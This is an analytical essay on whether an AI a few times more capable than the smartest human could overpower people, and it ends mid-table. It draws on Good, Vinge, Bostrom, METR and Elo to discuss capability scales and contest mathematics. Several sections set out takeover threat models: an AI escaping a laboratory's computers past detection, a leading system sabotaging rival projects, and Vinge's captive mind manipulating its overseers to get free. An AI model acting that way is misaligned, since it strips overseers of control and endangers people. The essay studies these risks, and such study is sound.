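# Could people contend with an AI a few times more capable than the smartest human, and would greater capability beyond that matter?

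## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Since the first electronic computers, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed machines more able than any person. Much of the discussion concerns enormous differences, such as machines that think a million times faster than a brain. According to one argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such differences are almost irrelevant. If people could not resist a system only a few times more capable than the smartest human, it would make no difference whether that system, or a rival built later, became a thousand times more capable.

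A government that accepted the argument would put all its effort into the time before an AI first became a few times more capable than the smartest human, since nothing it did afterwards could help. If it rejected the argument, it would have reason to keep planning beyond that point and to care a good deal about who was ahead and by how much. The argument has no standard statement. Different writers supplied its parts over some seventy years, usually to support other conclusions.

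### The argument in four steps

1. An AI system reaches several times the ability of the smartest human.
2. If the system's aims conflicted with those of people, it would almost certainly prevail.
3. A probability close to 1 has almost no room to rise, so further capability cannot change the result between people and the system.
4. The first system past the threshold, or whoever controls it, can stop others from catching up, so a rival's later gains do not count.

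The *capability gap* is how far one side exceeds another at getting results across many kinds of task, and the *several-fold threshold* is the supposed point of no return in step 1. "Several times" presupposes a scale for measuring ability, and the meaning of step 1 depends on which scale is used.

Step 3 is the claim of *saturation*. Let p(g) be the probability that a system with capability gap g prevails over people, and suppose that p(5) = 0.99. Because no probability exceeds 1, a system a thousand times as capable as the smartest human can improve on the five-fold system's chances by at most 0.01. In general, if the probability at the threshold is 1 − ε, further capability can add at most ε. The only other assumption is that extra capability does not make a system less likely to win, which few people would dispute. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 2. If p(5) were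 0.6, a thousand-fold system could be much harder to defeat than a five-fold one.

Step 4, the claim of *pre-emption*, concerns a different contest, between the leading system and whatever comes after it. Suppose that one laboratory's system reaches five times the ability of the smartest human in January, and another laboratory's system reaches a thousand times in July. Either would beat people with a probability of at least 0.99, so saturation is true. But the July system is two hundred times as capable as the January one, so saturation does not hold between the two systems. If the January system spent the six months on other things, or tried to stop its rival and failed, the July system may overturn whatever the earlier one arranged. Pre-emption is then false, although step 3 is still true.

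The reverse can also happen. The first system to cross the threshold might shut out a rival by sabotaging its project, while having only even odds of beating humanity. Neither claim implies the other, but they are easy to confuse because "it would make no difference" can naturally express both.

### Human level, superintelligence and decisive advantage

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, includes a serviceable definition of human-level AI in its glossary. It describes systems about as capable as humans across the vast majority of intellectual tasks, such as a program that could take over any remote worker's job.

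Superintelligence is a higher bar, and writers define it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, compares people's position beside such a mind to that of gorillas beside people. Barnett and Scher use humanity as a whole, rather than individuals, as the benchmark, and define a superintelligent system as one that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) similarly describe systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". A system a few times as capable as the smartest person has clearly passed human level, but whether it is superintelligent depends on the definition, and under the stricter ones it may well not be. A writer who says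 that people could not resist a superintelligence is therefore not necessarily claiming that they could not resist a system a few times as capable as the smartest person.

The strongest notion in this family is Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Barnett and Scher add that nobody else can effectively challenge the actor who has it. The advantage is relative to an actor's surroundings, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that dominating the world is much harder than destroying it, since domination may require safety from future attacks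 as well as existing ones.

Step 2 does not need anything so demanding. To *contend with* a system is to prevent, contain, reverse or bargain with what it does, which is less than defeating it outright. People who could not destroy a system might still contend with it by keeping it inside a few buildings or by controlling something it needs. They might also fail to contend with a system that never came near world domination. For example, a machine that wrecked civilisation and was destroyed along with it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage, but people would still have failed to contend with it.

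The saturation half of the argument thus requires only that people cannot contend with the system. Pre-emption requires a stronger advantage, in which the leader is secure even against opponents that do not yet exist and may turn out to be far more capable than it is. This is much closer to Bostrom's notion. A system could have the first advantage for years without gaining the second.

### Ability and motive

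All four steps concern what a system could do. Step 2 applies only if the system's aims conflict with those of people. The claim that they would conflict is a separate premise and needs its own evidence.

The British statistician I. J. Good, who worked out much of the early theory, treated an AI's capability and its conflict with people as separate matters. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought this might lead to utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) pictured a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner in every way, which could satisfy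 every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. People would have no need to resist such a servant, even though it would be far past the several-fold threshold.

Barnett and Scher expect conflict, but they list the difficulty of alignment (giving AI systems the objectives their developers intend) and the feasibility of a decisive strategic advantage as separate items among the assumptions they expect some readers to dispute. A reader can accept either assumption and reject the other.

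### Where the parts come from

The general idea behind step 2, without a specific multiple, goes back at least to 1951. Alan Turing wrote then that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Like the several-fold argument, this definition compares the machine with the single cleverest person, but it doesn't specify how many times more capable the machine must be. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better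 ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought that human survival depended on building one soon.

On this account, a machine a few times better than the best engineer is a stage that the process soon passes, and Good's argument depends on the improvement that follows. The several-fold argument differs from the older tradition mainly in not needing that further improvement. If step 2 is right, people would lose any serious conflict before an explosion had gone far, and even if one never happened. Good's authority therefore doesn't carry over to this argument, because he argued that the gap would become vast, not that a small one would be enough.

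Vinge came closer to arguing for step 2 directly. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to the outside, while their masters think a million times more slowly than they do. He was sure that over some years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. A year for a prisoner is then about half a minute for the masters, and the conclusion is hard to resist. If the prisoner thinks only five times faster, the masters have 73 days for each year of his thought, enough to hold meetings, take advice and change the locks. The prisoner may still get out, but the thought experiment no longer shows that he must, because its persuasive power comes from the million-to-one ratio.

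Vinge called this kind of superiority, a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock, *weak superhumanity*. *Strong superhumanity* would be a better kind of mind, though he found it hard to say what one would be like. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind sped up enormously, doubting that even a thousand years of a dog's experience would yield a single human insight. In both the original essay and the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he advised readers to base their guesses about the future on the strong form. That advice is in slight tension with saturation, the idea that nothing past the first step matters, but does not contradict it, because Vinge was asking what the world would be like afterwards and saturation concerns only who prevails.

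Support for the idea that a small gap in intelligence could be enough comes mainly from comparisons within biology and history. *Superintelligence 8*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his argument that because slightly expanded mental faculties made humans the dominant species, substantially greater intelligence would bring extreme power. Applying this argument to an AI only a few times more capable than the smartest human requires a bolder inference than Bostrom's, because it assumes that another slight difference would be enough.

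Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the bolder inference, with hedges, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that even small intellectual advantages can turn into large practical ones and can compound extremely quickly, and that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the advantages of AI to be "anything but small", and they suggest the scale with a calculation. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest biological neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this figure to illustrate what physics allows, not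 as a forecast. Their case for danger does not depend on a system five times more capable than the smartest human being unstoppable, so most of it would stand even if an advantage of a few times proved insufficient.

The idea of pre-emption has a separate history, which begins with the possibility of more than one machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one of his "futuristic oracles", under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He suggested, partly in jest, that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join into one. The earliest of these discussions of rivalry therefore ends in a merger, with neither side shutting the other out. Vinge also mentioned rivals, but to argue that no prohibition would work, because anyone who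 held back would only ensure that someone else built such a machine first.

The claim that the leader could shut the others out comes from Bostrom. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* on the blog Productivity Readers, a machine that developed strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to deal with its potential competitors and establish a *singleton*, a single power with ultimate control over the world. This assumes both a lead of months and a leader that is already strongly superintelligent. Step 4 draws the same conclusion about a leader with only a few times human ability. Bostrom's reasoning does not show whether such a leader could turn its head start into lasting control.

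Saturation is the least often stated of the four steps, perhaps because it seems too obvious to need stating once step 2 is in place. A related claim is common. Barnett and Scher, for example, hold that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because a misaligned system would cause extinction whether the United States or China had built it. That claim is about who builds the system. Their research agenda, a catalogue of about 400 questions, leaves open how capable the system has to be. In a scenario where the US government races for military dominance, they ask what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage would need, how quickly a project could reach it, and whether other countries could retaliate. They ask because, if some specific capability were enough, a project could aim for that, keep its systems less intelligent and run a smaller risk of losing control of them. They assume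 only that such an advantage is neither trivially easy nor impossibly hard to get. Their institute, MIRI, is also that of Yudkowsky and Soares, so the level remains an open question even among people who are convinced of the danger.

The threshold may be lower than a few times human capability, if human-level systems suffice in large numbers. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that programs able to replace human workers could give their developer an economic lead that could be turned into stable control. The threshold may also be much higher. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an earlier instalment of the reading group, participants debated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Or there may be no threshold, because the result depends on how suddenly a system improves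 and how well the world has prepared. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a view close to this in the same discussion. He argued that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, and that without it he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

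## What could "a few times more capable" mean?

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, shows where a person stands in a population. Test designers set the average score at 100 and usually make 15 points equal to one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Someone who scores 130 has done better than about 98% of the reference group, but does not have 1.3 times the intelligence of someone who scores 100. Such a ratio only makes sense if zero means "none", and an IQ of 0 means only that someone is almost seven standard deviations below the average. Similarly, water at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as water at 10 degrees, because zero on that scale is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat.

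"Three times as intelligent as the smartest human" therefore has no direct meaning. If the smartest human scored 160 on an IQ test, tripling the score would give 480, but no test could confirm it. IQ tests compare people with one another, and nobody would score anywhere near 480.

A better test would not necessarily solve the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people disagree about what intelligence is, and that even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to the ranks. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but Elo is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength, which has grown exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, a thousandfold advantage is only about four times as large as a fivefold one, so even the contrast between "a few times"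 and "a thousand times" depends on the choice of scale.

One recent test does have a true zero. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) asks AI systems to continue sequences and rates each sequence by how much searching it takes to find the rule behind it. The difficulty, in bits, is the amount of information needed to state the rule, given the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps a reference model takes to apply it. The method can produce and check puzzles too hard for any current system, and in a trial, twelve language models did worse on harder puzzles (a correlation of −0.79).

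Ratios of ability are valid on this scale but easy to misread, because each extra bit takes twice as much searching. A system that could search five times as much would gain only 2.3 bits, while doubling a score of 50 bits would take about a quadrillion times as much searching. The test also covers only finding patterns, and someone who is good at that may be poor at winning a conflict.

### Speed, copies and output

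In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* is a human-level mind that runs faster, much the same as Vinge's weak superhumanity. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one. A *quality superintelligence*, like Vinge's strong superhumanity, is vastly better at thinking. Speed and numbers have natural zeros, so it makes sense to say that one system is five times as fast as another or has five times as many copies. Quality has no such scale, although it is probably what most people mean by something several times smarter than Einstein.

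Speed is the simplest case. In his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines moving an AI as able as Einstein to a computer 200 times faster. Its thoughts would be the same, but if it had made a revolutionary discovery every five years, it would now make one about every nine days.

AI agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the software tasks they complete successfully, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If "a few times more capable" meant only faster, AI would already have reached that level, and speed alone has not made these agents impossible to stop.

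Copies are even easier to multiply. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that a developer can copy an AI's memories along with its code, so each new copy starts with everything the original has learned. They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). If all that growth went into running copies of one system, the number of copies would increase fivefold in a little over eight months.

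But five times as many workers rarely get five times as much done. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project's forecast of AI progress, assumes that the benefit of extra programmers working in parallel is roughly the square root of their number. On that assumption, a project needs 25 times as many programmers to match the effect of making each one five times as fast. How much copies help depends on how easily the work divides. METR gives the example of a thousand maths problems that each take an hour. A thousand people could finish them in an hour, so the set is not a thousand-hour task in the way that debugging a complicated system might be.

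Output per hour combines speed, numbers and the rate of success. If the best human security researcher finds two serious software flaws a week and an AI finds ten, the AI is five times as productive at finding flaws. This ratio is valid, but only for that task, and it can be misleading if some flaws matter far more than others. It may also have little to do with intelligence. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who regards intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On Chollet's view, a system that needed vast amounts of data and computation to become so productive might not be very intelligent.

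### Twice the human gap

The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence by gaps in ability rather than ratios of intelligence. At virtually all cognitive tasks, a superintelligence must be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 at some task and the best human scores 160, the gap is 60 points, so a superintelligence must score 280, which is 120 points above the best human.

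The definition works even if the scale has no true zero. If everyone's score went up by 1,000, the three scores would be 1,100, 1,160 and 1,280, and the AI would still meet the definition exactly, although its score would be only 1.10 times the best human's instead of 1.75 times. But the definition requires equal differences in score to represent equal differences in ability, including above 160, where no human has ever scored. If the scores were amounts of output, it might be more natural to treat gaps as ratios. The best human would produce 1.6 times as much as the median professional, and doubling that gap would mean multiplying the best human's score by 1.6 twice, so the AI would have to reach about 410.

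The forecasters choose a scale with a thought experiment. They imagine an unlimited number of people produced by the same process as the relevant population, as if on parallel Earths, and ask how rare a person as capable as the AI would be. They use a bell curve to convert that rarity into standard deviations from the median. If the invented scores above are IQ points, the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median, which about one person in 32,000 reaches, and the AI is 12 standard deviations above the median. Only about one person in 6 × 10³² would be that capable, so finding one would take roughly 7 × 10²² planets with Earth's population. No one can check that figure or know what such a person could do.

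The result also depends on which people are compared. Each extra point for the best human raises the bar by three points, one directly and two through the gap, which the definition doubles. To stop the bar from varying with the size and competence of each profession, the forecasters replace the actual median professional with the median person in a hypothetical group, in which everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, has had professional training in the task.

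Under the definition, the AI also has the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. An AI in conflict with people might have neither. The definition is a milestone for forecasting, and a system could reach it without being able to overcome serious resistance.

### METR's time horizon

Capability could be measured more concretely by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR timed human experts on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the system may need only a few minutes.

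Horizons have grown quickly. METR estimates a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. By early 2026, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added to its chart in May, it was at least 16 hours. METR warns on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its tasks don't go beyond about that length, and few of them are long, so a handful can change the estimate a lot. Earlier estimates were also quite uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Writing about the measure's limitations in January, Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind it, said he really had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours (METR, 2026).

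A time horizon has a true zero, so it can meaningfully double, but ability does not double with it. Suppose that a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If its horizon rises from 8 to 16 hours, its success rate goes from 92% to 96% on one-hour tasks, from 50% to 71% on eight-hour tasks, and from 3% to 18% on forty-hour tasks, where it succeeds nearly six times as often. METR fits a somewhat different curve to its data, but there too the practical value of a longer horizon depends on the task. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. They may have to intervene half as often, but the failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

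A more basic problem for the several-fold argument is that the measure breaks down above human level, where the argument begins. According to the AI Futures Project, a horizon of a given length naturally means that you should use the AI for much shorter tasks and hire a person for much longer ones. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon. Two such systems would get the same reading even if one were barely better than the best human and the other a thousand times better. An infinite horizon also wouldn't mean unlimited intelligence. Ord compares the horizon to the average time between failures of a machine, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. A system that never failed at METR's kind of task could still be bad at other things, and another system could solve much harder problems with much less computation. METR's measure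 is therefore useful for tracking AI's progress toward human level, but it can't identify a threshold several times beyond it.

### How wide is the human range?

If the difference between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny compared with the differences between species, an AI might go from ordinary to far beyond genius in one small step. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds this view and illustrates it with two charts. The chart he considers correct puts an ordinary person and Einstein in almost the same place. The chart he attributes to most forecasters puts them about as far apart as a mouse and a chimpanzee.

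Alexander supported this view in his FAQ with two invented scales. The last row of the table applies the AI Futures Project's definition to these scales, with the average person standing in for the median professional and Einstein for the best human.

| | Wide human range | Narrow human range |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 30 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 60 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 90 |
| Average person | 100 | 98 |
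| Einstein | 200 | 100 |
| AI at twice the human gap | 400 | 104 |

If AI gained two points a year, it would take 50 years to go from the average person to Einstein on the wide scale and another 100 years to reach the superintelligence in the last row. On the narrow scale, these steps would take one year and two years. Alexander preferred the narrow scale because of how long evolution took to produce these differences. Going from rat-like animals to chimpanzees took about fifty million years and major changes to the brain, while going from chimpanzees to people took only about five million years. Going from an average person to Einstein took no evolutionary time, since he was a product of ordinary variation.

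A year later he was less sure. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he discussed evidence from Katja Grace that chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. If the human range were tiny, they should have passed through it quickly. Grace's explanation was that harmful mutations can make some people much less able than others without making it any easier to improve on the best. Similarly, a broken part can make a machine work badly, but an engineer learns little from it about how to design a better machine. Alexander thought this left too much unexplained. He considered the possibility that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is enormous.

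Physical measurements do not settle the matter, because the answer again depends on whether we compare ratios or differences. On a measure of brain size relative to body size, Alexander gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans three times as high as chimpanzees, so the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio. But the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference, at 5 units compared with 2.

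Intelligence could also go far beyond the best humans. Alexander mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that a form of genetic engineering, taken to its limit, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. If that were right, the AI in the earlier example, at 12 standard deviations, would be near the bottom of the range above the best humans. But the calculation makes the large assumption that the effects of genes keep adding up far beyond the level of anyone who has ever lived.

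If the range is narrow, AI developers might have very little time between reaching human level and reaching the several-fold threshold. And since the difference between an average physicist and Einstein mattered so much for physics, a similar difference above Einstein might matter too, even if it took little engineering to produce. But this second inference is about scientific discovery, and it doesn't show that people would struggle to restrain a physicist slightly better than Einstein.

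### More than one dimension

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that measuring intelligence on a single scale is a mistake. He thinks intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. Squirrels can remember where they hid several thousand acorns, and calculators are better than people at arithmetic. He sees no scientific basis for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly expects AI systems to surpass people in many ways, but not any one system to be better at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. He notes that machines as a group have surpassed human physical abilities, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

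An AI that was better than every person at every relevant ability would be more capable under any weighting, so "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning even though Kelly is right that there is no uniquely correct way to combine these abilities into one number. A system also doesn't have to be better at everything to win a conflict. A tank can't climb a ladder or tie a knot, but an unarmed person has no chance against it in the open. Being better at the abilities that win conflicts would be enough, and those probably include planning, deception, persuasion, breaking into computers and designing weapons. *AI as IA* (2025) describes Bostrom's category of "domain-specific" superintelligence, which vastly surpasses people within one field and is of no use outside it.

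Kelly's objection still makes step 2 harder to defend. Anyone who claims that people could not resist a system has to say which abilities would make resistance fail and why people could not exploit its weaknesses. A system that was brilliant at breaking into computers but unable to maintain a power station would depend on people for electricity, and they could use that to bargain with it.

Current AI systems are uneven in this way. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026 that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could let an ordinary user take control of a machine. Yet METR reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. At that rate, a system with a five-hour horizon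 in software would have a horizon of three to seven and a half minutes on these visual tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Those measurements come from systems released in 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but closing a gap of this size would take several doublings even if software ability stood still.

In the other direction, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Ord suggests that some unevenness may last because much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Abilities may therefore level off in areas where success is harder to verify.

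A set of scores describes such systems better than a single number does. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and uses a well-educated adult as the standard for each. For the several-fold argument, the domains would have to matter in a conflict, and the standard would have to be the best human in each.

### Versions that can be tested

Speed is the easiest version of the claim to test. Researchers could run the same AI at its normal speed and at five times that speed in a security exercise, and count how often the human defenders lose. They could also vary the number of copies. These experiments would show how much a known multiple of speed or copies changes the outcome, but not what happens when a system is better at thinking.

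A test of output would have to specify the task and the resources. For example, researchers could measure how many networks the best human intruder can enter in a week, find an AI that can enter five times as many, and see whether defenders can still detect it and shut it out. The AI Futures Project's definition allows a more limited test. Researchers could check whether gaps in ability, measured in standard deviations, predict who wins when people compete, but they would have to extrapolate to an AI beyond the human range.

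One could also define "five times as capable" directly by results, as odds of five to one in a contest with the smartest human. Such an AI would win five contests out of six, a probability of 0.83, which is well below the 0.99 in the example of saturation.

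## Why might a modest advantage decide a contest?

Anyone who accepts step 2 for a system a few times more capable than the smartest person must explain how a lead of that size gives it a 99% chance of prevailing over people, or odds of 99 to one. Two mechanisms could produce this result. A small edge can accumulate over many decisions, and some kinds of contest give the better side a chance of winning far out of proportion to its lead. Both mechanisms depend on certain conditions, the most demanding of which is that the two sides begin with comparable resources.

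### A curve that flattens

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that chess players use around the world. It converts the difference between two players' ratings into a forecast. A player who is d points ahead has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. In words, every 400 points of lead multiply the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. With a lead of 400 points the ratio is 10 to 1, so the stronger player expects 10 of every 11 points.

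| Rating lead (d) | Ratio of expected scores | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.640 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.990 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |

Magnus Carlsen at his peak, with a rating of 2,882, was about 800 points ahead of a strong club player.

The first 400 points of a rating lead raise the expected score by 0.409, the next 400 by 0.081, and the 400 after that by only 0.009. The gains shrink because nobody can score more than one point per game, not because ability stops growing. A player with a 1,200-point lead would still be expected to score 0.909 against a player with an 800-point lead over the same opponent.

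The formula also quantifies the difference between saturation and pre-emption. If people are rated zero, the first AI 800 and a later rival 1,600, the two AIs have expected scores of 0.990 and 0.9999 against people, but the rival also has an expected score of 0.990 against the first AI. To stay safe, a leader needs something the formula doesn't include, such as a larger share of resources or a way to prevent a contest with the rival.

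Elo's formula also assumes that odds multiply. If A is a 3 to 1 favourite against B, and B is 3 to 1 against C, A should be a 9 to 1 favourite against C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, showed that this assumption can fail even when the players have a clear order. To put numbers on their example, suppose the best player beats each of two others 55% of the time, while the second-best beats the third 95% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the best player a 96% chance against the third, but the true figure is 55%. The formula also rates the second-best player above the best, because the second-best wins more games overall.

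In some games, players can't be clearly ranked by strength. In the strategy game StarCraft II, one player may beat a second, who beats a third, who beats the first. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes exceptions to a consistent ranking among Go programs and in human chess. So an AI that beats the smartest human won't necessarily beat everyone else by a wider margin, since someone with an unusual approach might do better against it than the smartest human does.

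Luck can also limit how often the more capable side wins. In *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, the physicists Jerdee and Newman (2023) assume that a coin toss decides a contest with probability α and that skill decides it otherwise. Even an infinitely good player then wins with a probability of only 1 − α/2. If luck settled one contest in ten, the limit would be 0.95, and no amount of capability would bring a system to 0.99. The system's chance of winning would still level off as its capability grew, but people would keep winning one contest in twenty.

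Jerdee and Newman fitted their model to fifteen data sets. They found little sign of this kind of luck in sports and games, but strong evidence of it in many social hierarchies, where low-ranking animals sometimes beat much stronger ones. The result for games is weak because most matches pair players of similar ability, and it is hard to infer the cause of an upset between near-equals. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a conflict between people and an AI.

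### Small edges that accumulate

Suppose two sides compete over a series of decisions. Each decision counts equally, none affects the others, and whoever wins the majority wins the contest. One side has a 55% chance of winning each decision, which is odds of only 1.2 to 1. Its chance of winning the contest is about 63% if there are 11 decisions, about 84% if there are 101, and about 99.9% if there are 1,001.

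If the better side has a 55% chance of winning each decision, it expects to finish 10 ahead after 101 decisions. Chance typically moves that margin by about 10 in either direction, so ordinary bad luck can wipe out the lead. After 1,001 decisions, the better side expects to be 100 ahead, and chance typically moves the margin by only about 32. This is because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the effect of chance grows with the square root of that number. Raising the chance of winning each decision from 55% to 60% cuts the number of decisions needed for a 99% chance of overall victory from about 540 to about 130.

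This is probably the best reason to think a modest advantage could be enough. A serious conflict would involve many decisions, and a system that was slightly better at nearly all of them might never need a brilliant plan. If the arithmetic applied without qualification, a system would need well under "a few times" the ability of the smartest human to win.

This relies on the decisions being independent, however. Suppose the 1,001 decisions fall into 11 groups of 91, and every decision in a group depends on a single judgement, such as what the opponent is trying to protect. Each group then goes entirely one way, so the better side's chance of winning drops from 99.9% to 63%, as if there had been only 11 decisions. If all 1,001 depended on the same judgement, the chance would be 55%. A thousand copies of one AI would tend to share its blind spots, so they might make far fewer than a thousand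 independent decisions.

The other assumption, equal weight, fails when a single blunder outweighs everything else. If an AI has to take 100 steps to escape from a laboratory's computers, has a 99% chance of avoiding detection at each, and is stopped by a single detection, it succeeds only 37% of the time. The same arithmetic can work against people, because if they have to stop 100 separate attempts and have a 99% chance of stopping each one, at least one attempt succeeds 63% of the time. Much therefore depends on which side can fail and still win, and that may not be the side that makes better decisions.

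Differences in skill can also compound within a single project. In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, the software engineer Steve Newman describes a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long. The finished program may also take four times as long to run, if it has twice as many components and each uses twice as much processing time. Large projects have more than two levels of planning and execution, so the gap can widen further. A twofold difference at each of five levels would make a 32-fold difference overall.

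Steve Newman illustrates the value of a good plan with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. You can find how far the fly travels by adding up an infinite series of shorter and shorter trips, but it is easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the answer immediately and then explained that he had summed the series. Newman was unsure what the story implied for his model. The story suggests that enough speed can make up for a worse plan, in which case the advantages of speed and good planning don't always multiply.

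Some work is also limited by things other than skill. A crane operator can't work faster than the crane, and AI researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Steve Newman didn't know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. Under the several-fold argument, that range is very wide, running from a little past human level to the level where further gains no longer matter.

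### Starting with less

In the examples so far, neither side had more money, computers or allies than the other. Economists study unequal starts with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examines a version that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced:

p₁/p₂ = (C₁/C₂)^m.

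Here C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' resources, p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning, and the exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the contest. If m is 1, the contest works like a lottery, and a side with twice the resources has twice the other side's chance of winning. If m is 2, it has four times the chance. As m becomes very large, the side with more resources becomes certain to win, as Frederick Lanchester's classic equations of combat assume. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests "rich-rewarding" when m is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1.

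Hirshleifer mentions that one could adjust each side's resources for how effectively it uses them, but he leaves this out. It is a natural place to put capability. Let k be the capability ratio, meaning how many times as much an AI achieves with given resources as people do. Let r be the AI's starting resources divided by people's. The AI's effective strength is then kr times that of people, and its probability of winning is

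p = (kr)^m / ((kr)^m + 1).

To find the capability ratio an AI would need, divide p by 1 − p. The result is (kr)^m, which is the AI's odds of winning. Taking the m-th root gives kr, and dividing by r gives

k = (1/r) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/m).

The advantage the AI needs is the m-th root of the odds it needs, multiplied by the ratio of people's resources to the AI's. The next table shows the results for a 99% chance of victory.

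| Decisiveness | k needed with equal resources | k needed with a tenth of the resources | k needed with a thousandth of the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
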